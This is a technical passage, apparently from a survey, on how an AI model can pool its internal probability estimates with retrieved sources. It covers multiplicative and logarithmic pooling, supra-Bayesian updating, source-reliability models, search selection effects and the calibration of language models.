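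With the die, dividing 1 to 25 by 1 to 5 gives 1 to 5, or a probability of 1/6 again. When there are more than two sources, the assistant divides by the prior odds once for each source after the first. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who know that 80% of days there are sunny. If each friend gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the pooled estimate stays at 80% with this correction but rises to 98% without it.

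The uncorrected pool is the special case in which the shared prior is 0.50. For the tram line, other priors give very different answers:

| Shared prior | Corrected pool of 0.30 and 0.80 | What the estimates reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.87 | Both sides have evidence for an opening |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | Only the forecaster has evidence |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | The evidence points in opposite directions |
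| 0.80 | 0.30 | Only the assistant has evidence |

If the assistant knows nothing specific about this line, its prior of 0.30 might be based only on the fact that about 30% of such lines open on schedule. If the forecaster started from the same base rate and then learned more, the assistant should adopt the forecaster's 0.80, because that estimate already includes the base rate and the assistant has nothing to add.

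This full deference is consistent with Bayes' rule, even though the final answer no longer depends on the internal estimate. The benchmark prior weight of one assumes a fixed likelihood ratio, but here the ratio is the report's odds divided by the prior odds, 4 ÷ (3/7), or about 9.3. A higher base rate would raise the prior odds and make the same report proportionally weaker evidence, so the final odds would still be 4.

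The corrected formula adds the log-odds of the two reports and subtracts the log-odds of the prior, so the result always converts to a valid probability. Doing the same with the probabilities themselves can give impossible results. For example, two reports of 0.80 and a prior of 0.20 would give 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.40.

#### When the priors differ or are unknown

Suppose the assistant started from a prior of 0.20 and the forecaster from 0.50. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, show that the assistant can keep its own prior and take only the forecaster's evidence by dividing out the forecaster's prior. A prior of 0.50 has odds of one, so dividing by those odds leaves the answer at 0.63. Dietrich and List suggest that groups compromise by combining their priors with a logarithmic pool, since the priors rest on shared background information, and then adding everyone's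 private evidence. Here that gives 0.77.

An assistant rarely knows a web page's prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if it multiplies its odds by the page's anyway, the result is the same as multiplying the two priors first and then updating on all the evidence. They think this can be reasonable when the source's prior reflects real expertise, such as experience with many similar cases that the source never mentions, but less so when it reflects only optimism. Easwaran and colleagues handle an optimistic source by choosing a "break-even point", the report that should leave the listener's estimate unchanged, and dividing the source's odds by the odds at that point. If the tram's promoters usually say 0.60, their 0.80 raises the assistant's estimate from 0.30 to 0.53, while a report of 0.50 would instead lower it to 0.22.

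All these corrections require knowing something about the source beyond the number it reports. *The Epistemology of Disagreement* goes further and argues for modeling the source directly instead of looking for a function that combines the two probabilities.

#### How the question divides the possibilities

The prior also explains why the multiplicative pool can give a different answer when the same question is split into different options. Suppose again that the model gives "this year", "next year" and "later" probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the forecaster gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.77 for this year, compared with 0.63 when the only options were yes and no. The uncorrected pool implicitly assumes a prior of 1/3 for this year when there are three options and 1/2 when there are two. With a prior of 1/3, the yes/no version also gives 0.77.

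A consistent prior doesn't always remove the difference. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people each give the middle of three answers a probability of 1/3. If both favor the first answer, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the pool lowers the middle answer to 0.29. If one has those probabilities and the other has them in reverse, the middle answer rises to 0.40, because it is the only one that neither person thinks unlikely. A yes/no question about the middle answer would hide this information. A discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* traces a similar inconsistency to the experts' disagreement about how likely the remaining answers were if the main one was false. When a source gives probabilities for several answers, the assistant should generally pool the probabilities before grouping the answers, provided the source can tell the answers apart.

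### The order of the sources

Multiplicative pooling also solves the problem of the café planned for one of the tram stops. Suppose the assistant assigns probabilities in the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 : 6 to both opening, only the tram opening, only the café opening, and neither opening. The tram and the café then each have a 0.30 chance of opening. One page gives the tram a 0.80 chance, and another gives the café a 0.60 chance. Pooling with the first page multiplies the proportions for the two combinations in which the tram opens by 8 and the other two by 2. Pooling with the second multiplies the proportions for the two in which the café opens by 6 and the other two by 4.

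| | Both open | Tram only | Café only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| After the tram page | 16 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| After both pages | 96 | 32 | 12 | 48 |

The café ends up at 108/188, or 0.57, and the tram at 0.68. The order in which the assistant reads the pages can't affect these results, because each page only multiplies the entries by fixed numbers. With equal-weight averaging, the café would end up at 0.52 if the assistant read the tram page first and 0.57 if it read the café page first.

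Pettigrew and Weisberg's proof that only upco always has this property relies on four conditions. The result must rise with the listener's own estimate when the source's estimate is 0.50. Two estimates of 0.50 must give 0.50. Small changes in the estimates must not make the result jump, and swapping the two estimates must not change it. The last condition is the most restrictive because it limits the proof to sources that are equally competent and well informed. Pettigrew and Weisberg think some weighted version of upco is probably right for unequal sources, but they do not prove it.

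The logarithmic pool meets all four conditions, but its result still depends on the order of the pages, because with equal weights the latest page always gets half of the total weight, as in averaging.

### Pooling rates instead of events

Multiplicative pooling can produce too extreme a probability when sources are estimating a rate. Easwaran and colleagues describe an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two times out of three. Two people draw a coin together, and both give heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplying their odds gives 0.69, which is impossible because even a biased coin lands heads with a probability of only 0.67. They should instead pool their opinions about which coin it is. Each gives a probability of 0.6 that the coin is biased, so multiplying those odds gives a 0.69 probability that it is biased and a probability of heads of about 0.62.

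Pettigrew and Weisberg show that upco works especially well for hypotheses of this kind. Suppose two people start with no preference among the possible biases of a coin, and each flips it 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. They multiply their updated probabilities for each possible bias, then rescale. The result is exactly what someone would believe after seeing all 40 flips. Averaging their probabilities would instead produce two peaks, implying that the coin is probably biased one way or the other, even though 20 heads in 40 flips is evidence that it is close to fair.

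Similarly, the two experts who each studied eight past tram lines both reported 0.80, when their combined records supported 0.83. Multiplying the odds of the two reports gives 0.94, which is much too high. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each possible long-run rate gives 0.83. Their records are independent given the long-run rate, but not given only whether the next line opened on time, because both records still depend on the unknown rate. An assistant that retrieves two success rates should therefore combine the underlying counts, if the sources give them.

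#### What the logarithmic pool loses

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, find that the equal-weight logarithmic pool has the opposite fault and is underconfident when sources have separate data about a rate. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 flips and another sees 30 in a different 100, the pool matches the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 flips, not 100 in 200. The estimated rate is right, but the pool uses only half the data. With 50 people, it would use only a fiftieth. For the two tram experts it gives 0.80, the same as either expert alone.

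They also respond to a 2023 argument by Baccelli and Stewart for logarithmic pooling. If two people who share a prior give probabilities for every possible sequence of flips, instead of every possible bias, the logarithmic pool recovers their combined evidence exactly. This works because either person can veto a sequence by giving it zero probability. Each person does this for every sequence that conflicts with what they saw, so the pool keeps only the sequences that neither has ruled out.

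Pettigrew and Weisberg make three objections. Other rules, such as a pool based on the harmonic mean, pass the same test. If the two people had different priors, the pool blends the priors as well as the evidence, which the listener might not want. And someone who lists their probability for every sequence has usually revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them what they saw.

The logarithmic pool has an advantage over upco when the same two people pool repeatedly. Suppose they each flip a coin once, pool their opinions about its bias, and then do both again. One gets heads and then tails, and the other gets tails twice, so a quarter of the flips are heads. In the second round, upco counts the first two flips again, which gives the same result as six flips with a third of them heads. The logarithmic pool keeps the proportion at a quarter, although it still gives the four flips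 the weight of only two.

The alternative is to use upco and divide out whatever the two have already exchanged, but this requires a record of past exchanges. An assistant that consults the same forecaster several times in one task would need that record to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### Extremizing

Forecasting researchers often average the log-odds of several forecasts and then multiply the average by a number greater than one. This is called *extremizing* because it moves the result away from 0.50. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues proposed a simple version that uses past forecasts to set the multiplier. That same year, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. Random errors tend to pull forecasts toward the middle of the scale, since a forecast near 0 or 1 has little room to err outward. Individual forecasters also stay closer to 0.50 to allow for what they don't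 know, even when others in the group know it.

Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds to reach a point between the two pools. A multiplier of one gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool, and a multiplier equal to the number of sources gives the multiplicative pool. For two reports of 0.80, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.80, 1.5 gives 0.89 and 2 gives 0.94. The right multiplier depends on how much information the sources share. Easwaran and colleagues suggest, for example, that if five partly dependent sources carry as much information as three independent ones, each should have a weight of 3/5. This is the same as averaging their log-odds and multiplying by three. The multiplier should be lower if the sources are overconfident.

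Moving away from 0.50 makes sense only if someone without information would start at 0.50. A participant in the discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* makes the related point that averaging log-odds works better when uninformed estimates are near 50%, because more extreme estimates then tend to come from people who know more. With the fair die, multiplying the averaged log-odds by two turns two reports of 1/6 into 1/26 again.

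The remedy is to measure the distance from the shared prior instead:

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + multiplier × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

When the multiplier equals the number of sources, the result is the multiplicative pool with the shared prior divided out. When it is 1, the prior cancels, leaving the logarithmic pool. If 20% of similar tram lines open on schedule, the assistant's answer is 0.57 with a multiplier of 1, 0.75 with 1.5 and 0.87 with 2.

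## Supra-Bayesian updating: treating a claim as evidence

The pooling rules need a probability from each source, but most retrieved claims come without one. Supra-Bayesian updating can still use these claims because it treats the source's statement as data, like a thermometer reading. The assistant applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim is false.

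The idea developed in management science. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, described a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, asks several experts for probability distributions and has to combine them into one. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out the first theory of consulting experts that fully followed Bayesian principles. In it, the decision maker writes down what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the expert's opinion. Easwaran and colleagues credit the name "supra-Bayesian" to Keeney and Raiffa (1976).

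A 1977 sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proves that a decision maker should multiply their own probabilities by a calibrated expert's and rescale (the multiplicative pool). This rule agrees with Bayes' rule only if "calibrated" means that the odds in each report equal its likelihood ratio. It isn't enough that 80% of reports of 0.80 come true. Morris later tried to derive a multiplicative rule from axioms. In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1986), Dennis Lindley objected that one of the axioms leads to a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases that a coherent Bayesian approach avoids.

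Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, distinguish two ways to use the supra-Bayesian approach. A decision maker who has an opinion can use that opinion as the prior. If the aim is to find out what a rational scientist would conclude from the experts alone, the prior should contain as little information as possible. Similarly, an assistant normally starts from its internal estimate, but it should start from even odds if a user asks only what the sources support.

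### Flat assertions

Suppose a local news site says that the tram line will open this year. The site says this about 80% of the lines that open on time and 20% of the lines that don't. The assistant's own estimate is 0.30, so out of 1,000 lines like this one, it expects 300 to open on time. The site will make its claim about 240 of those and about 140 of the 700 that open late. Of these 380 claims, 240 are right, so the assistant's new estimate is 0.63.

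A more careful site might make the same announcement for only 5% of the late lines. It would then make it for 240 lines that open on time and 35 that open late, so the probability would be 0.87. Reducing false announcements helps more here than reducing missed ones. If the first site announced every on-time line instead of 80% of them, the probability would rise only to 0.68.

A single accuracy figure can't replace the two rates. The first site is right in 63% of its announcements when 30% of lines open on time, but would be right in 90% in a city where 70% do. The assistant would have to estimate both rates from the site's record.

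An announcement from a site that announces 8% of on-time lines and 2% of late ones also raises the assistant's probability from 0.30 to 0.63, because the ratio of the two rates is the same. Finding no announcement lowers the probability to 0.10 if the site usually makes one, but only to 0.29 if the site rarely does.

### When there are many possible answers

Suppose the user asks which of a city's eleven tram lines stops at the museum. The assistant gives line 4 a probability of 0.30, then retrieves a page whose author says it is line 4 and gets such questions right 80% of the time. How much this claim should raise the assistant's probability depends on what the author says the other 20% of the time.

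If the errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong lines, the author would name line 4 by mistake only 2% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02 = 40. But if line 4 stopped at the museum until its route changed last year, authors who haven't heard about the change will tend to name line 4 by mistake.

| If line 4 is wrong, share of the author's errors that name it | Chance of the page naming line 4 by mistake | Likelihood ratio | New probability of line 4 |
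|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% | 40 | 0.94 |
| Half | 10% | 8 | 0.77 |
| All | 20% | 4 | 0.63 |

The error rate is 20% in every row. Agreement on a specific answer is strong evidence only when the source is unlikely to give that answer by mistake. An assistant should therefore give more weight to agreement on an obscure date than to agreement on a popular misconception.

The errors may also depend on which answer is right. Suppose that the page is a scanned timetable that says line 9, and that the assistant's own estimate gives line 9 a probability of 0.10 and line 4 a probability of 0.30. With evenly spread errors, line 9 rises to 0.82 and line 4 falls to 0.06. But if the scanning software misreads a 4 20% of the time, always as a 9, line 9 rises only to 0.53 and line 4 rises to 0.39, because a misread 4 is one of the main ways for a 9 to appear on the page.

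A full description of the source needs the probability of each stated answer given each true answer. With eleven lines, that means 121 probabilities, of which the assistant can choose 110 freely. If the assistant assumes that every line has the same error rate and that errors are spread evenly, it needs only one number, but common mistakes then look like strong evidence.

### Estimates of a quantity

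For a numerical question, the assistant needs to know how far a source's figures tend to fall from the truth. The simplest version uses normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. If the assistant's error and the source's error are independent, the precisions add, and the new estimate is the average of the two figures weighted by precision:

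new precision = internal precision + source's precision

new estimate = (internal precision × internal estimate + source's precision × source's figure) ÷ new precision

Suppose the assistant estimates a trip along the whole tram line will take 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. A page lists 40 minutes, and figures from this source have a standard deviation of 3 minutes around the truth. The precisions are 1/36 and 4/36, so the page's figure gets four times the weight of the assistant's estimate. The new estimate is 38 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

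This is an average of estimates, and it differs from a linear pool of the two distributions. A linear pool with the same weights would also have a mean of 38 minutes, but its standard deviation would be 5.5 minutes, because it treats the two distributions as alternatives instead of as separate evidence about one number.

The source may also err consistently in one direction. If the operator's published times are usually 5 minutes too short, the assistant should read 40 minutes as 45, and its new estimate becomes 42 minutes, longer than either original figure. Hartley and French see this correction as an advantage over Cooke's Classical model, a widely used linear pool that weights experts by their performance on test questions. That model gives a consistently biased expert little weight, while a Bayesian can correct the bias and keep the information.

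The normal version can go badly wrong when a source makes a very large error. If the page lists 300 minutes because of a misprint, the formula gives 246. Lindley's *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* illustrates the advantages of using t-distributions, which have thicker tails than normal distributions and so make very large errors less surprising. If an assistant modeled the page's errors with a t-distribution and its own with a normal distribution, it would treat 300 minutes as a mistake and stay near 30.

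Adding precisions can also easily lead to overconfidence. Ten pages like the first would reduce the standard deviation to less than one minute if their errors were independent, but pages often copy from each other. Hartley and French report that early Bayesian models often produced distributions that were much too narrow, because they treated experts as interchangeable and ignored how well calibrated each expert was.

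### When the source's reliability is unknown

An assistant often knows little about a source. When it does, the source's claims are also evidence about how reliable the source is. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, a listener will mostly learn that the stranger is unreliable. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two influential models of this reasoning, one from a 2003 book by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann and one published by Olsson in 2011.

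In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. The listener doesn't know which, and updates the probability of the claim and the probability that the source is reliable together. Suppose the assistant gives the tram line a 0.30 chance of opening this year and a news site a 0.60 chance of being reliable. An unreliable site would say "yes" half the time, whatever the truth. The site says "yes". The probability of each combination, including that answer, is:

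| | The line opens this year | The line doesn't open this year |
|---|---|---|
| The site is reliable | 0.30 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.18 | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0 = 0 |
| The site answers at random | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.14 |

These add up to 0.38, of which 0.24 comes from cases where the line opens, so the probability of the claim rises to 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. This matches the earlier result because a site like this says "yes" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The probability that the site is reliable falls from 0.60 to 0.18/0.38 = 0.47 because it published a claim the assistant thought unlikely.

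The more implausible the claim, the more trust the site loses:

| Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after | Trust in the site after (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Trust in a source rises when the assistant's own probability for the claim is higher than the chance that a source answering at random would make it. That chance is 0.50 for a yes/no question but 1/11 for the eleven tram lines. If a site names line 4, the assistant's favorite at only 0.30, trust in the site rises from 0.60 to 0.83, because a source answering at random would rarely have picked that line.

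People reason in broadly the same way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, showed participants claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" from either a nurse or a drug addict. Participants trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, and their trust in a source also affected how much a claim persuaded them.

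Olsson's model allows for a wider range of sources. The listener assigns probabilities to every level of reliability, from always wrong to always right, and uses the average reliability to update on the claim. With an average of 2/3, a "yes" raises the probability of the tram line claim from 0.30 to 0.46 and lowers the average to 0.62. If the average is below one half, the listener treats the source as *anti-reliable*, and a "yes" makes the claim less likely.

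#### Rare statements

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a more general listener, who only partly trusts their account of how a source behaves and so mixes it with an alternative account. Bovens and Hartmann's model is a special case, in which the main account is that the source is always right and the alternative is that it answers at random.

Under partial trust, the size of the two rates matters as well as their ratio. Noor and Yang give the example of a text from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the request is probably genuine. If the sibling almost never texts, a scam is more likely, even if the sibling's own messages would be equally good evidence of need in both cases.

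The same applies to the two news sites with a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose the page has a 10% chance of being fake, and a fake page would make this claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The announcement then raises the assistant's estimate to 0.59 if the real site usually announces openings, but only to 0.43 if it rarely does.

#### When the internal estimate is wrong

Joint updating is dangerous when the assistant is wrong about a claim, because it will then lose trust in the sources that are right. Suppose a new company took over the city's trams after the assistant's training ended. A news site reports this correctly, but the assistant had given the takeover a probability of 0.01, so its trust in the site falls to 0.03. The site then says that the new line will open this year. This second report should have raised the assistant's estimate from 0.30 to 0.63, but now raises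 it only to 0.31.

The assistant can reverse the damage only if it has stored the reason it lost trust, and not just the 0.03. If it later confirms that the new company did take over, Bovens and Hartmann's model raises its trust in the site to 0.75, and the announcement about the tram line then gives 0.75 as well.

Storing the two results separately also causes errors when a source repeats itself. Suppose the site says "yes" about the tram line twice, and an unreliable site would pick its answer at random each time. Updating on both answers at once gives the claim a probability of 0.75. But if the assistant updates on the first answer, then treats the new values of 0.63 for the claim and 0.47 for the site's reliability as independent when it updates on the second, it gets 0.83. This is wrong because, after the first answer, the site is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true.

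Merdes and colleagues point out that avoiding this error requires the listener to remember every report and recalculate from the start each time. They also think this gives too much influence to the listener's initial trust, whose effect more reports on the same claim don't remove.

Simulations suggest that the simpler, step-by-step version brings little benefit. In work extending *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), Merdes and colleagues gave simulated agents ten reports from one source about one claim. Agents that started at even odds and updated their trust were about as accurate as agents that kept it fixed at 0.66. Neither kind could detect a source that consistently lied, because the lies agreed with each other and the agents started out trusting the source. Agents judged sources better when they were told how often such claims were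 true. But when nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, the agents that updated their trust almost ignored the reports.

Communication can make the problem worse. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated groups of 50 agents who shared their opinions. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents who updated their trust were more accurate at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the updating groups split into lasting camps, probably because agents came to treat reports from the other side as evidence for their own view.

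These simulated agents were not ideal Bayesians, but Noor and Yang find a form of confirmation bias even in a listener who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a single report. It occurs when the source is more accurate than the listener's alternative account of it suggests. If the listener is already confident enough, reports against their view lower their trust in the source, and their opinion on average moves further in the direction it already leaned. The amount of distrust affects the size of this bias but not its direction. The bias would disappear if the listener trusted the source as much as its accuracy warranted, so it comes from misjudging the source rather than from updating trust as such.

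### How the assistant found the page

An assistant's evidence is that a particular search returned a page making a claim. The right likelihood ratio compares how probable that result was if the claim is true with how probable it was if the claim is false. This ratio can depend heavily on the search query.

Suppose ten pages discuss the tram line. Each independently has an 80% chance of saying the line will open this year if it will, and a 20% chance of saying so if it won't. If a neutral query returns one of the ten at random and it says "yes", the likelihood ratio is 4, and the assistant's probability that the line will open this year rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

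Now suppose the assistant searches for "tram line opening on schedule", and the search engine returns a page that says "yes" if any of the ten pages does. If the line will open on schedule, at least one page almost certainly says "yes". If it won't, the chance is still 89%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.12, and the assistant should raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.32, even though the page may be identical to the one that the neutral query returned.

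Searching for the opposite claim as well doesn't solve the problem. If "tram line delayed" returns a page that says "no", the assistant has learned only that the ten pages disagree. In this example, that is equally likely whether or not the line opens, so the probability goes back to 0.30. Counting the pages on each side would be more useful. If the first query found no page that said "yes", that would also be very strong evidence of a delay.

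The nearest case in Noor and Yang's paper is a sender who wants people to believe something and reports it whether or not it is true, so the report has a likelihood ratio of one. Search results for a leading query come close to this kind of report even though nobody intends to mislead, and a company that writes pages to match common queries may produce such reports on purpose.

The assistant's own opinion can affect the query too. If it expects a delay and searches for news of one, it will probably find some, and should give that news less weight than if a neutral search had found it. An assistant usually knows what it searched for but not how the search engine ranked the results, so it can often tell which conclusion the selection favors but not how strongly.

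### The cost of a full model

The main practical objection to supra-Bayesian updating is the number of probabilities it requires. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone considering two yes/no questions, which have four possible combinations of answers. If another person reports probabilities for these combinations in steps of 0.25, there are 35 possible reports. The listener needs a probability for each combination paired with each report, which makes 4 × 35 = 140 probabilities. With two other people and steps of 0.1, the listener needs over 300,000.

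The listener may also have no basis for these probabilities, especially when the source is a stranger. Hartley and French call working out such likelihoods the key challenge in implementing Bayesian methods, and add that the results can be too sensitive to the inputs. Practitioners have used these methods less than pooling.

Once a source has made a statement, Bayes' rule needs only the probability of that statement under each possible answer, not a full model of the source. Noor and Yang include this among their axioms, on the grounds that the source did not make the other statements it could have made. An assistant could therefore read the page first and, for a yes-or-no question, estimate only two probabilities.

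However, an assistant that judges those numbers after reading a statement can make a different mistake, because almost any statement can then seem like just what a reliable source would say. If the assistant gave a high probability to every statement it happened to read, the probabilities of the possible statements would add up to more than one. Considering what else the page might have said is a useful check, even though those alternatives don't appear in the formula.

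Another reply is that pools approximate the full calculation with less work. Genest and Schervish showed that the average needs only a weight and an expected report for each source. The multiplicative pool has a simple model of the source built in, so nobody has to supply one. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a source reports in steps of 0.1, and if the claim is true, the chance of each report is proportional to its size. The source then reports 0.80 with probability 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false. This gives the familiar ratio of 4, which nobody had to estimate.

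Robert Clemen's 1986 reply to Morris, *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, argues that the multiplicative rule leaves no room for dependence between the decision maker's assessment and the expert's. The decision maker has to calibrate the expert before using the rule, and doing this properly brings back the difficult task the rule was meant to avoid.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, offers some evidence on when Bayesian updating is worth the extra work. When stored claims came from sources of varying reliability and the system had information on how reliable each source was, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest claim scored 74.3. When the system treated every claim as equally reliable, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 and keeping the latest claim scored 73.5.

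The study also estimated reliability from a speaker's wording, with lower estimates for words like "maybe" and higher ones for words like "confirmed". On a test with conflicting claims, this method scored 100, while a capable language model given all the original statements in order scored 83. The method failed when the confident statements were the false ones.

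## Calibration and reliability: how much each side should count

The pooling formulas work only as well as the probabilities that go into them. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to claims that are true 81% of the time, its raw estimate will have more influence on the answer than its record justifies. An assistant should therefore correct both its own estimate and the retrieved report before combining them, or build the correction into the weights.

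### Correcting overconfidence

A simple way to describe an overconfident source is that its log-odds are too large by a constant factor, k:

stated log-odds = k × justified log-odds

If stated log-odds are k times the justified log-odds, dividing them by k corrects them. A stated probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. If k is 2, the justified log-odds are 1.47, which is a probability of 0.81. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes about 4.4 to 1.

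The correction can change which answer the model should give. Suppose a page contradicts the model's answer, and a page like this is ten times as likely to do so if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If the model starts from its stated 0.95, the odds that its answer is right fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 0.66, and it keeps the answer. If it starts from the corrected 0.81, the odds fall to 0.44 to 1, a probability of 0.30, and it should give the answer up.

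Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate a weight of one as the prior. Because the stated log-odds are k times the corrected ones, this is equivalent to giving the stated log-odds a weight of 1/k, or one half in this example, where k = 2. A model that gives its stated log-odds a weight of 0.5 may therefore be correctly adjusting for its own overconfidence.

The same correction applies to a retrieved report. With separate factors for the two sides, the multiplicative pool becomes

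pooled log-odds = internal log-odds ÷ k1 + reported log-odds ÷ k2

In the tram example, if the model's log-odds are twice what they should be and the forecaster's are right, halving the model's log-odds raises the result from 0.63 to 0.72. An underconfident source has a k below one and gets a weight above one. If the forecaster's 80% predictions came true 90% of the time, the right weight would be about 1.6. A linear pool also needs correcting after pooling, because the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident.

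As with extremizing, the starting point matters. Dividing by k shrinks estimates toward 0.50, but if 20% of similar tram lines open on schedule, the assistant should shrink toward 0.20, and a stated 0.95 with a k of 2 becomes 0.69. *Platt scaling*, a standard method, covers both cases by fitting two numbers to a record of past estimates and outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

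Here a plays the same role as 1/k, and b moves all the estimates up or down. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, but it needs more data. Neither method can distinguish between answers with the same stated probability. If a model assigns 99% to 40 answers and 30 are right, the best correction is 75% for all 40.

### How well calibrated current models are

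Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it with example answers and human ratings, a stage called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes research from 2022 to 2025 showing that token probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage and that post-training makes their calibration significantly worse. One reason is that reward models often favor confident responses, whether or not they are right. *DiCal* (2026) also describes overconfidence as a frequent result of post-training.

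Stated confidence has different faults. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that it is sometimes better calibrated than token probability in post-trained models, and that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly on the other. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without special training, models tend to state a few high values however well they perform. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that these values separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do.

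A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. Recalibration can correct values that are too high without making them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An assistant with a record of past answers should therefore start from the measure that separates them best, even if its raw values are far too high. On mathematics problems, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) finds that combining token probabilities over a model's whole chain of reasoning separates right and wrong answers, although raw token probabilities are often bunched near the top of the scale.

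Post-training can also improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalizes confident errors, after which most of the model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence. Models already seem to have the information they need for good calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, almost unrelated to the pattern that governs stated confidence. Adjusting stated confidence to match this information made it much better calibrated.

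Forecasting shows how large the problem can be without such adjustments. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 yes/no questions from a prediction market, without letting them search. The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 0.50 scores 0.25. Every model did worse than that. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, favored the right side on 63.5% of the questions but scored 0.273. If it had given its favored side a probability of 0.635 every time, it would have scored 0.23. Its opinions contained information, and its overconfidence more than canceled the benefit. (Newer models have replaced all of these, and may do better.)

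### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall in which a model can decline to answer, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the *hallucination rate* as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a correct one.

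Leading models differ greatly on this measure. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The rate can also change quickly. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% with only modestly lower accuracy.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use probabilities. A model that says it is 40% sure of its guesses and is right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but all its wrong guesses count against it. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

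A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are reliable. Suppose a model answers 10% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It answers 8% of the other 90% wrongly, which is 7.2% of all the questions, so only 58% of the answers it gives are right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, the model gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is then about 57%, but 87% of the answers it gives are right.

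When an assistant compares its own answer with a page, that 87% is a better starting point than the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate determines how much the model's decision to answer should raise the odds that it is right. A rate of 57% multiplies those odds by 1/0.57, or about 1.8, while a rate of 4% multiplies them by 25.

### Estimating reliability from a record

The likelihood ratio of a flat assertion is the source's *hit rate* (the share of true claims it endorses) divided by its *false-alarm rate* (the share of false claims it endorses).

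The false-alarm rate is often hard to observe, because nobody records the false claims a news site could have published but didn't. It is easier to check what share of its published claims turned out to be true. Dividing the odds of that share by the odds of the base rate gives the likelihood ratio. If 80% of a site's announcements that a tram line will open on time prove right in a city where half of all lines do, the ratio is 4. In a city where 70% of lines open on time, the same record gives a ratio of 1.7.

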